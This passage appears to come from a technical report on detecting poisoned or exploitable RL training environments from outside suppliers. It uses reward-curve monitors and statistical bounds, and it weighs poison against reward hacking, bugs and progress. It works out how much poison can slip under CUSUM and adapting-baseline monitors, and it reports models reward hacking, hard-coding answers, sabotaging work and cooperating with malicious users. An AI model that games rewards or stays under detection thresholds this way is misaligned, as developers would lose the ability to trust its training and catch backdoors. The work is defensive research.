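A monitor could detect the fall in variance only by logging the variance for each task and averaging it over the right tasks. Suppose the pass rate on every poisoned task rises from 50% to 80%. With 8 rollouts per task, the expected measured variance falls by 0.079, from 0.219 to 0.140. These values are slightly below p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, because small groups underestimate variance. For a single task, the random error in this change has a standard deviation of about 0.089, so the fall is too small to distinguish from noise. Averaging over all 200 poisoned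 tasks reduces the standard error to 0.006, so the same fall is about twelve standard errors.

The monitor would have no list of the poisoned tasks, so it would have to find them through their supplier or delivery batch. If one supplier had delivered only those 200 tasks, the fall in variance would be easy to measure. If the supplier had mixed them with 1,800 honest ones, the average fall across all 2,000 would be about 0.008. An honest improvement from 50% to 60% success on the other tasks would lower their variance by about as much.

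Even a clear fall in variance would have to be compared with honest tasks in the same subject that started at similar pass rates. The variance might fall faster on poisoned tasks, or fall across a whole poisoned batch at once while honest tasks improve one by one. Guo and colleagues plotted the spread for poisoned tasks only, so their figure can't be used to check this. The fall may also come too late to help. In Moya and colleagues' equations, the balance between wrong and correct accepted answers shifts at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, so most of the learning has already happened by the time the variance is small.

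### Curves in later studies

*Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in coding agents by supervised training, which lowered their reward on clean tasks. A short phase of GRPO then restored the reward, and the backdoor worked about as well after GRPO as before. With a 4-billion-parameter model, six steps brought the reward close to the clean baseline on two benchmarks, excluding runs that timed out. A 9-billion-parameter model was within 0.7 points of the baseline after twelve steps, and after twenty-two steps it scored 57.8% on one benchmark, compared with 51.3% for the clean model.

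A developer watching this GRPO phase would have seen reward rise quickly, as it should. The only odd feature was the low starting point, which a developer could notice only by comparing it with a clean model's scores. Developers who buy or download a trained model often have no clean version to compare it with.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies faulty graders, not deliberate poison, but its method provides the information missing from the reward curve. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards from deliberately degraded graders and scored every rollout separately with an exact checker, so they could measure the gap between the reward and the true score at each step. As the grader's error grew, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply when the grader was too generous as when it was too strict.

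A developer could run a stricter checker on a sample of purchased tasks in the same way, which would expose graders that accept wrong answers. It would not have exposed the poison that Guo and colleagues planted, because the rewarded responses also answered the tasks correctly.

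## Poisons shaped or spread thinly to stay under the alarm threshold

A poisoned environment may change the scores without triggering an alarm, either because its scores resemble those of unpoisoned environments or because the change is too small to stand out from noise. Every monitor has to tolerate some variation, so some poison can always pass. A developer can calculate how much and choose settings that keep the amount small.

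### Attacks that resemble normal activity

Security researchers call an attack that imitates normal activity a mimicry attack. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied programs that detect break-ins by watching an application's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. One of them, pH, records every run of six consecutive requests during normal use and later counts the runs missing from its record. It caught a published attack on a file-transfer server. Wagner and Soto then searched for a version of the attack containing only recorded runs. Their first search failed because normal use never included three of the requests the attack needed. After replacing those three, they found a harmful sequence with no unfamiliar runs, which no alarm threshold could have caught.

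They checked the sequence against a record of normal use but did not launch it at a protected machine, and they tried only one attack on one application. The experiment therefore shows that mimicry is possible but does not measure how often it would work.

The attack succeeded because pH's record of normal behaviour was broad enough to contain a harmful sequence. Wagner and Soto recommend keeping such records as small and precise as possible, and checking more details of each request. The equivalent for reward curves is to compare each curve with a narrow peer group on several measurements. A climb from 30% to 60% over 500 steps is ordinary among coding environments, but it may stand out among those with similar task lengths, graders and starting pass rates. However, narrow groups have fewer members, which causes more false alarms.

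### Poisoning the baseline

An attacker can also change what the detector treats as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a detector that learned an internet backbone's usual traffic patterns from one week's data and looked for floods in the next. Trained on clean data, it missed 4% of simulated floods. When the attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic along the target route during the training week, it missed 24%. Because the detector retrained every week, extra traffic that passed in one week became part of the next week's normal pattern. Raising the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

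*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) found that the attacker's knowledge made a large difference. It compared attackers who knew nothing about current traffic, attackers who could see one link, and attackers who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. With 10% extra traffic, the last group raised the miss rate to 38%, though the researchers call such knowledge unrealistic. The researchers tested the slow version of the attack on simulated traffic because the real network changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker.

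Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who study detectors for industrial plants, argue that attackers have a reason to corrupt the data a detector learns from, because it is difficult to cause serious physical damage while evading the detector.

### The most that can pass

For CUSUM, a short calculation gives the limit. Divide training into windows, and let $x_t$ be the excess in window $t$, meaning the measured pass rate minus the forecast, in percentage points. The monitor subtracts an allowance $k$ from each excess so that ordinary noise doesn't build up, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches $h$:

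$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The sum can never be lower than the second term, so $x_t \le k + S_t - S_{t-1}$. Adding this up over $T$ windows, starting from $S_0 = 0$, cancels all the intermediate sums:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \;\le\; kT + S_T \;<\; h + kT$$

The last step holds because $S_T$ is below $h$ if there has been no alarm.

With $k = 0.5$ points, $h = 5$ points and 200 windows, the total excess is less than 105 points, or about half a point per window. This limit holds however the excess is spread over time. A single window can contribute at most 5.5 points, and after a burst the sum falls by only half a point for each window that matches the forecast. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that intermittent attacks are especially effective when strict limits on false alarms force a high threshold. A higher $h$ allows bigger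 bursts but has little effect on the limit on the total over a long run, where $kT$ is much larger than $h$.

Reducing $k$ therefore seems helpful, but it also makes false alarms more frequent. The table assumes that honest noise has a standard deviation of one point per window and uses a standard approximation for bell-curve noise. The last two columns show what happens if the developer adjusts $h$ to keep false alarms at one per 940 windows.

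| Allowance $k$ | Most excess in 200 windows, $h = 5$ | Windows between false alarms, $h = 5$ | Adjusted $h$ | Most excess with adjusted $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 113,000 | 2.6 | 202.6 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 940 | 5.0 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 140 | 8.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 60 | 14.5 | 34.5 |

For a developer monitoring 50 suppliers over 200 windows each, halving $k$ from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing $h$ raises false alarms from about 10 to about 70. Adjusting $h$ avoids this and still cuts the limit to 58.5 points, but it makes the monitor more sensitive to forecast errors. If the forecast is 0.2 points too low, false alarms come every 200 windows with $k = 0.5$ and every 110 with $k = 0.1$ and its adjusted threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes the same compromise for industrial sensors, where the sum grows without any attack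 if the allowance is too small, and an allowance that is too large can hide an attack.

A noise level of one percentage point is also optimistic, because near a pass rate of 50% it requires 2,500 independent rollouts per window. In a run with 256 rollouts per update, a supplier that accounts for a tenth of them would need about 100 updates to fill one window.

### Why an adapting baseline is weaker

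The calculation assumes that the forecast does not depend on the environment's own scores. Suppose instead that the monitor moves its baseline a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. If a hack raises the pass rate by 0.05 points per window, the baseline never falls more than 0.5 points behind. Without noise, and with an allowance of 0.5, the sum stays at zero and the alarm never sounds, whereas with a fixed forecast it would sound at about window 24. After 200 windows the pass rate is 10 points too high, and the total excess is about 1,000 points, compared with the limit of 105 for a fixed forecast. In practice, noise would eventually push the sum over the threshold, so a hack would have to raise the pass rate more slowly than this to stay hidden.

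More generally, if the baseline moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the new value in each window, the excess that can pass is at most about $k\lambda T^2/2$. This limit grows with the square of the number of windows, while the limit for a fixed forecast grows linearly. An accidental hack that spreads slowly through the model's answers has the same effect as a planned attack.

### Results from water plants and power grids

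*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) argues that detection rates are useless for judging a monitor against an attacker who knows its settings, because that attacker always stays below the threshold and is never detected. The paper instead plots the damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms.

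In a test on a room-sized water treatment plant, the attacker falsified the reading from a tank's level sensor so that the tank kept filling, and it overflowed if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. A test that judged each reading separately let attackers spill water, except at thresholds so low that false alarms were common. CUSUM prevented spills at a setting that produced one false alarm about every 170 minutes. It did better because an attacker can use the full threshold at every step against the simple test, but only the allowance against CUSUM. In the numerical example, a test of separate windows with the same false-alarm rate would have a threshold of 3.1 points and let through about 610 points in 200 windows, compared with 105 for CUSUM.

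In another stage of the plant, attackers tried to make the water dangerously acidic. This took more than five minutes when the researchers used CUSUM with the best of three prediction models, and less than three with a simple linear model. No model prevented it indefinitely, which is what one would expect from the $kT$ term.

Urbina and colleagues also used recorded data from a working water facility with more than 100 controllers. Using one signal to help predict another that was closely correlated with it reduced the possible damage further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. Peer comparison similarly fails when one supplier controls most of the group.

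The attacks in all these experiments left some trace in the measurements, but an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make the readings match the predictions exactly. Similarly, a poison that never changes the pass rate produces no deviation for a reward monitor to add up.

### What a supplier could know

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the prediction model, the test and the threshold. A supplier knows much less because it does not see the developer's reward curves, forecasts or peer groups. But it can run public models on its own tasks, and could train a small one on them to see what a normal curve looks like. It also learns from customers who reject tasks for being too easy or too hard.

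Wagner and Soto expected attackers to learn what is normal by examining similar machines, and argued that a rough approximation would be enough, but they did not test how accurate it would be. For reward curves, the approximation would probably be poor because the timing of honest progress depends on the other tasks in the run, as Huang and colleagues' multiplication experiments showed. Even for a single fixed model with a pass rate near 50%, measuring that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 10,000 rollouts.

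A supplier also has imperfect control over the scores. Urbina and colleagues found that attackers have more trouble staying undetected when they attack an actuator, such as a pump, than when they falsify a sensor, because they can't fully predict how the physical system will respond. A supplier writes the grader that returns the scores, which gives it some of a sensor attacker's power, but it can't predict how the developer's model will answer. So it would have to leave a wide margin below a threshold it doesn't know.

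That uncertainty mainly stops a supplier from using the whole allowance. It offers little protection if a very weak poison is enough.

### Whether weak poisoning still works

The experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that it can. Their 200 poisoned tasks worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data, and produced only 8,000 rollouts. If a large supplier mixed these evenly into the 500,000 rollouts of the numerical example, and their pass rate averaged 30 points above the forecast, the supplier's pass rate would rise by 0.48 points. That is just below the allowance of 0.5, but noise would carry the sum to the threshold after about 40 windows on average, so CUSUM would very probably raise an alarm during the run of 200 windows. If the pass rate on the poisoned tasks was only 6 points above the forecast, the supplier's pass rate would rise by about 0.1 points. The first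 alarm would then come after about 430 windows on average, compared with 940 for an honest supplier, so the run would probably end without one.

A monitor that tracked the 200 tasks as a separate delivery batch would do better. Even after allowing for correlated rollouts, the 30-point rise would be well over ten standard errors and the 6-point rise about three.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a different result for another kind of attack, in which models train on poisoned answers. It found that the percentage of poisoned data mattered, not the number of samples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was as effective as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. That comparison alone doesn't rule out that a fixed number is enough, since 2,000 samples might already be plenty. Both mixes were 40% poisoned, which is far more than a supplier is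 likely to poison unnoticed.

In the water tank, the excess is the damage, so limiting the excess limits the damage. In training, however, the same number of extra passes could teach a harmless formatting habit or a dangerous backdoor. A developer could adapt Urbina and colleagues' measure by planting harmless backdoors of different sizes in small test runs. This would identify the strongest planted behaviour that goes undetected at a given rate of false alarms, but only for the kinds of backdoor tested.

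### Counter-measures and their costs

**Fixed reference periods.** The developer can base the forecast on earlier runs or on environments it has checked, so that an environment's own recent scores can't change it. This restores the $h + kT$ limit. However, an old reference becomes wrong as training changes, and honest progress then causes alarms. *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, Abstractions Lab's guidance for intrusion detection, recommends a compromise in which updates continue unless the baseline drifts abnormally, and an analyst approves large changes. It suggests an alert for shifts of more than 20% in key measurements. A slow hack that raised a baseline from 50% to 60% would only just reach that level. Honest pass rates often rise further during training, so an analyst would have to approve many harmless changes, though fewer if drift were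 measured relative to peers.

ANTIDOTE makes the baseline harder to distort by using the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting model. This method protects a baseline built from many environments, but not one built from a single environment whose recent scores are all inflated.

**Long-window tests.** Evidence too weak to trigger an alarm in a single window adds up over many. In the numerical example, the noise in the total over 200 windows has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so an excess of 105 points is more than seven standard deviations. An alarm limit of three standard deviations would reduce the excess that can pass to about 42 points. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) derives a similar result for physical systems, where a longer window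 shrinks the set of undetectable attacks and a higher threshold enlarges it.

Forecast accuracy again limits what the long test can detect. If forecasts for honest suppliers are typically wrong by 0.3 points throughout a run, those errors add up to 60 points over 200 windows, and the three-standard-deviation limit rises to about 185 points. The long test would then be weaker than the original CUSUM bound, although the same forecast errors would also cause more CUSUM alarms. A long test is also slow, so it may detect a backdoor only after the model has learned it. The simplest arrangement is to run both tests, using CUSUM to catch sudden changes and the long test to decide which suppliers' environments people should read after the run.

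A developer can keep its peer groups and thresholds secret, but Wagner and Soto warn that secrecy is rarely a reliable defence, since attackers can usually obtain and study a popular detector. Secrecy helps somewhat more here, because a supplier can't run the developer's monitor on the developer's model and can only test the threshold by delivering a suspicious environment to the developer. But former employees know the settings, and a supplier learns something each time the developer questions or accepts an environment. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest supplier to contest a mistaken flag. It takes little effort and is a reasonable extra precaution, but a developer should choose thresholds that would still be acceptable if every supplier knew them.

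**Limits on each supplier's share.** *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* shows that an unrestrained attacker can succeed in poisoning a detector that keeps learning, but that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic strictly bounds how far they can shift it. Capping a supplier's share of training similarly limits the number of bad rollouts, but with diminishing returns, because fewer rollouts make the supplier's pass rate noisier and the monitor then needs a larger allowance. Halving the supplier's rollouts reduces the number of extra passes that can escape detection by only about 29%, from 2,625 to about 1,860 in the example.

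Caps also limit how much data any one company can poison, but a cap of a few per cent in a large run still leaves room for 200 tasks. Caps work only if the suppliers are separate companies. If one company sold through ten names, each with a tenth of the rollouts, each name would have its own allowance, and the number of extra passes that could escape detection would rise from 2,625 to about 8,300. The developer could close that gap by capping each original builder, but would have to trust or verify the suppliers' records of who made each environment.

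## Working out whether an anomaly is poison, reward hacking, a bug or progress

When an alarm sounds, reviewers have to work out whether poisoning, reward hacking, a bug or real progress caused it. Poisoning is the most serious explanation but usually the least probable, because honest people often write weak graders.

### How often honest graders accept wrong answers

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks. The model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on the same inputs. In 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported 28.6%, but Rajan lowered the figure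 after finding that three of the original 14 tasks accepted only the real fix.

The rate depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs. Both models saw part of the real fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the patches may also be valid alternatives to the project's fix. If a task counts only when the patch gives a different result on a case the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

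Audits of other collections found similar rates. Rajan found that 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks in R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, accepted a wrong patch. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models that researchers asked to cheat found exploits in 409 of 1,860 terminal tasks, also 22%.

These audits measure what a grader would accept from a model that is trying to cheat, but a model in training may never find the exploit. Rajan therefore also checked patches that had already passed their tests and that developers had released as training data. Wrong fixes made up 6.9% of 873 accepted patches in the SWE-smith collection, 5.4% of 485 in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Language models made all of these final judgements. A second model reviewed the SWE-smith cases and disagreed often enough that the SWE-smith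 rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%.

### Weighing poison against carelessness

Bayes' rule combines these rates with whatever the reviewers find. For some evidence $E$, it gives

$$\frac{P(\text{poison}\mid E)}{P(\text{honest flaw}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{poison})}{P(\text{honest flaw})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{poison})}{P(E\mid\text{honest flaw})}$$

Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 is poisoned, which is purely an assumption, and that 22.4% have an honest but weak grader. Before anyone looks at the task, the odds are 2,240 to 1 against poisoning. Now suppose a reviewer finds something 100 times likelier in a poisoned task than in an honestly flawed one. The odds are still about 22 to 1 against poisoning. The result changes with the rate of honest flaws:

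| Rate of honest flaws | Odds against poisoning | Chance of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 57.8% (tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could cheat) | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 22.4% (tasks that Sonnet 4 could cheat) | 22 to 1 | 4.3% |
| 6.9% (wrong patches in SWE-smith's data) | 6.9 to 1 | 13% |
| 2.3% (wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces) | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |

The lower rates are probably better when the alarm comes from the model's own behaviour, because a weak grader that the model never exploits doesn't raise the pass rate. The chances in the last column are slightly too high in every row, because the calculation leaves out real progress and other kinds of bugs.

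A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would move the 22.4% case to odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of poisoning. If two reviewers notice the same odd line in a grader, that counts as only one piece of evidence.

Poisoned tasks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across suppliers. Suppose that 1 supplier in 100 is malicious and poisons 1% of its tasks, which gives the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Once investigators confirm that a supplier has poisoned one task, each of its other tasks has a 1 in 100 chance of being poisoned. Evidence that would normally leave odds of 22 to 1 against poisoning then gives odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour.

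The factor of 100 is the least reliable number in the calculation. Estimating it requires knowing how often poisoned tasks produce the evidence, and there are hardly any confirmed cases to learn from. It is easier to study how often unpoisoned tasks produce it.

### The normal course of reward hacking

The wrong answers that an ordinary weak grader accepts may not change much during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using five seeds (starting values for the random number generator). One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

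This check predicted well which tasks would reward wrong answers during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it had marked as weak, 45.9% of passing answers failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The overall share of such passes did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained model already produced most of the same kinds of wrong answer, so training had not taught the model to look for weak tests. A share of accepted errors that starts near zero and then climbs steeply therefore needs another explanation, most often a newly discovered exploit.

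In the experiments with planted judge biases, hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, so a developer needs a prediction for its own training settings to judge whether an onset is unusual.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator that makes such predictions. They collected 325 training runs of the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, under 33 training recipes. A recipe includes the starting model, task order, learning rate and number of rollouts per task. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. The onset varied between recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe, and models that hacked more often before training did not always reach it sooner.

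SimHack keeps a table $S_t$ with three probabilities for each prompt, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary rollouts $B_t$ from the table and then updates it:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The first term strengthens or weakens tendencies that a prompt already has, and the second adds tendencies that spread from other prompts. The program learns both terms from a few real runs. (In practice it applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.)

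The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached the halfway mark in its runs. The paper sets the onset to the final step in such cases. Without that recipe, the errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

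The simulator also estimates how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises the chance of hacking on others. The prompt with the highest estimate asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the example hack returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Such blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible examples, but it later dominated the run. Reviewers could therefore start with the highest-ranked prompts, even if other prompts have more hacks.

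When an alarm fires, the simulations serve as a null model of ordinary hacking. If the simulator were exact, ordinary hacking would start before all 100 simulated onsets in only about 1 run in 101. If half of all poisoned runs had such an early onset, seeing one would be about 50 times likelier under poisoning, and the odds against poisoning would shorten from 2,240 to 1 to about 44 to 1. The real factor is smaller because the simulator has errors of up to 19% on individual recipes. An early onset could also mean that the grader has an easier exploit than those in the reference runs.

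The evidence for SimHack covers only two kinds of loophole, one that let the model write its own test function and one that let it memorise visible examples. The researchers tested only small models, and the predicted recipes used prompts from the same pool as the reference runs, so a developer would have to repeat the reference runs for newly purchased tasks. Those runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. The method also needs a program that labels each rollout as a hack or not. Nobody can write that program for a poison that hasn't been recognised, so SimHack is better suited to checking whether a known exploit developed normally than to finding an unknown one.

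### Warnings before the jump

EleutherAI, a research group, tried to detect hacking while it was still too rare to see. Its method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards a cheat, lets the model finish, and corrects for how improbable those words were. For $m$ such openings $y_i$, the estimated hacking rate is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

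where $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in a cheat and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would write the opening itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source of the openings would. The best openings came from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained on cheating answers without any reasoning.

The estimates were poor early in training. At the first checkpoint the method gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Later estimates sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The trend was more useful, since ranking the cases by their trend over the first few checkpoints placed all six in which hacking later passed 10% ahead of the other ten.

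That perfect score is weak evidence of how the method would perform on real training runs. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on cheating, so the method mostly had to distinguish cheating-trained models from ordinary ones. The study also used supervised training on examples of cheating instead of RL, and required knowing the types of exploit in advance.

EleutherAI had originally intended to use RL for *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with hints in the problem description. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the weak and the secure grader's scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of the gap came from honest attempts with bugs that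 the tests missed.

By contrast, even smaller Qwen3 models hacked readily in the SimHack runs, where the exploit was much simpler. EleutherAI also found that, after supervised training on cheats, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. A flawed grader may therefore cause no hacking in one model and a lot in another, so a normal reward curve from one developer's model doesn't show that an environment is safe for other developers' models.

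### Tests that separate the causes

Once reviewers suspect an environment, they can examine more than its reward curve. The table lists five tests and the result each cause would most likely produce.

| Test | Poison | Reward hacking | Bug | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read rollouts from before and after the jump | Passing answers contain something unwanted, perhaps only on some prompts | Passing answers share a shortcut | Similar answers get different scores | Better answers, which also pass stricter checks |
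| Repeat with another seed | Usually recurs | Often recurs, at another step | Recurs only if the fault is in the files | Usually recurs, at another step |
| Look for the same flaw at other suppliers | Usually limited to one builder | Often widespread | Widespread if suppliers share tools | No flaw to find |
| Test the model outside the task | Planted behaviour, perhaps only with a trigger | Sometimes cheating elsewhere | Little change | Better at similar tasks |
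| Retrain without the environment | Planted behaviour weakens or disappears | Less hacking, unless other environments allow it | Little change | Skill may weaken |

Reading rollouts takes the least effort of these tests and is usually the best one to start with. Reviewers can first regrade stored answers from before the jump with the current grader. If the old answers now score higher, somebody changed the grader or the environment, and the model didn't cause the jump. If the scores are the same, the reviewers compare passing answers from before and after the jump.

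If 10% of passing answers contain an unwanted feature, a reviewer who reads 20 of them has a 12% chance of seeing no example. If only 1% contain it, the chance is 82%. Early examples of a hack can also look innocent. In EleutherAI's experiment, 35 of the 56 cheating answers found at one early checkpoint had reasoning that never mentioned anything like an exploit, compared with 32 of 192 at a later one. Reviewers who read only the first suspicious rollouts may mistake a hack for an accident, so they should read later ones too.

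Running the answers is more reliable than asking a language model to judge them. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits and found that 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct fix. When another model judged that a test blocked an exploit, running the test confirmed this in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked. A stricter test should therefore accept a known correct answer before anyone uses it to reject the model's answers.

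**Rerunning with another seed** changes the random choices in training, including the words the model samples. *Hacktrace* (2026) lists ten runs that differed only in their seed. Seven ended in hacking, with pass rates of at least 90% on the visible tests and under 2% on the full set. Two collapsed and solved nothing, and one did not hack but had a low pass rate. If hacking appears in 70% of runs, a single repeat will look clean 30% of the time even though the flaw is still there, while three repeats will all look clean only about 3% of the time.

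Repeating a run mainly identifies temporary faults, such as a database that was overloaded for an afternoon. It does little to distinguish poison from a grader that is weak by accident, because both remain in the files from run to run. In Zhang's experiment, 13 tasks were among the 20 largest sources of wrongly accepted answers under all five seeds. A developer can save computing power by starting the repeats from a model saved shortly before the jump.

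Reviewers can search other suppliers' environments for the same grader code and try the exploit on them. If graders from six unrelated suppliers all compare only the last line of the output, the cause is probably a common bad habit. Surviving a careful review doesn't make a flaw suspicious either. Rajan found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had just spent 404 hours of engineering time repairing. A flaw that appears in only one delivery is somewhat more suspicious, but most one-off flaws are still mistakes. A shared flaw could still be poison, because a poisoner could copy a common mistake or supply several companies as a subcontractor.

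**Behaviour outside the task.** Poisoning normally aims to change what the finished model does for its users, so reviewers can compare the models from before and after the jump on requests unrelated to the task. Harmful behaviour there doesn't prove poisoning, because ordinary reward hacking sometimes leads to it too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that Anthropic trained on real coding environments, which learned to hack and then also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. In the paper's own setting, as its title says, hacking did not lead to egregious misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a result between the two.

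A behaviour that depends on a feature irrelevant to the task is better evidence. In the earlier example of a grader that treats one company's name as a trigger, reviewers can submit the same patches twice, once with that name in the prompt and once with another. A grader without such a trigger should give the same scores both times. The test takes minutes because it doesn't involve the trained model, but reviewers have to guess the trigger.

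**Retraining** without the environment shows whether it caused the behaviour. When Nautiyal retrained without the boosted rollouts, the planted behaviour weakened. This is the most expensive test, and it can easily find nothing. In Zhang's comparison, runs with weak tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than runs with the larger set of tests, but their pass rate on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower. With five seeds per group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. For a suspected backdoor, the developer should measure the planted behaviour itself, because a difference in general ability is likely to be too small to detect.

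### Why a curve cannot show intent

Suppose a malicious contractor and a careless one deliver exactly the same files. The training program runs them in the same way, so every reward, rollout and gradient has the same probability in both cases. If $F$ stands for the files, $D$ for the training data and $I$ for the builder's intent, then $P(D \mid F, I) = P(D \mid F)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(I \mid D, F) = P(I \mid F)$$

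The reward curve may help investigators choose which files to read, but once they have the files, it provides no further evidence of intent. This holds only if the supplier can't change the environment during training. If the supplier hosts the environment on its own servers, investigators also need a timestamped record of each change.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that sells RL training, describes an experiment that supports the same point. Researchers secretly rewarded a small model for including a particular word in its stories about an ancient forest. They planted every one of these rewards on purpose, but how soon a word took over depended on how often the model already used it. "Forgotten" was in 7.8% of the stories before training and reached half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps, while "Tuesday"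 started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The rare words followed the same kind of curve as the common ones, but later.

Accidental rewards can produce behaviour that looks planted. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins far too often. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and it was especially common in ChatGPT's replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality setting. A habit that depends on a setting resembles a backdoor with a trigger. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed a reward signal that favoured such words and filtered its training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

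A harmful accepted answer doesn't establish intent either. In one wrong patch that Rajan found in training data, a login service had stopped checking signatures. In another, a website cookie was sent to every subdomain, which the setting was supposed to prevent. The tests had not checked for these problems. Reviewers should submit both the secure and the insecure version of a patch to the grader. If it accepts both, it was probably written carelessly, but accepting only the insecure version is much harder to explain as an oversight.

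Investigators can also check the version history to see who wrote the suspicious rule, when, and whether it was in the first draft or added after the grader already worked. Access logs may show that an intruder made the edit from a hijacked account, in which case the supplier is also a victim. Earlier drafts, test runs of the trigger, messages and unusual payments are more direct evidence of a plan. A developer usually has no right to see a supplier's internal records unless the contract grants it, so the developer has to negotiate access before anything goes wrong.

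A developer can remove an environment or go back to an earlier saved model without knowing whether the problem was deliberate. Intent matters more for deciding how far to search. If the problem was an honest mistake, checking the environments that use the same grader code is usually enough, but if it was deliberate, the developer has to examine everything the same person could have edited, including environments with normal reward curves.
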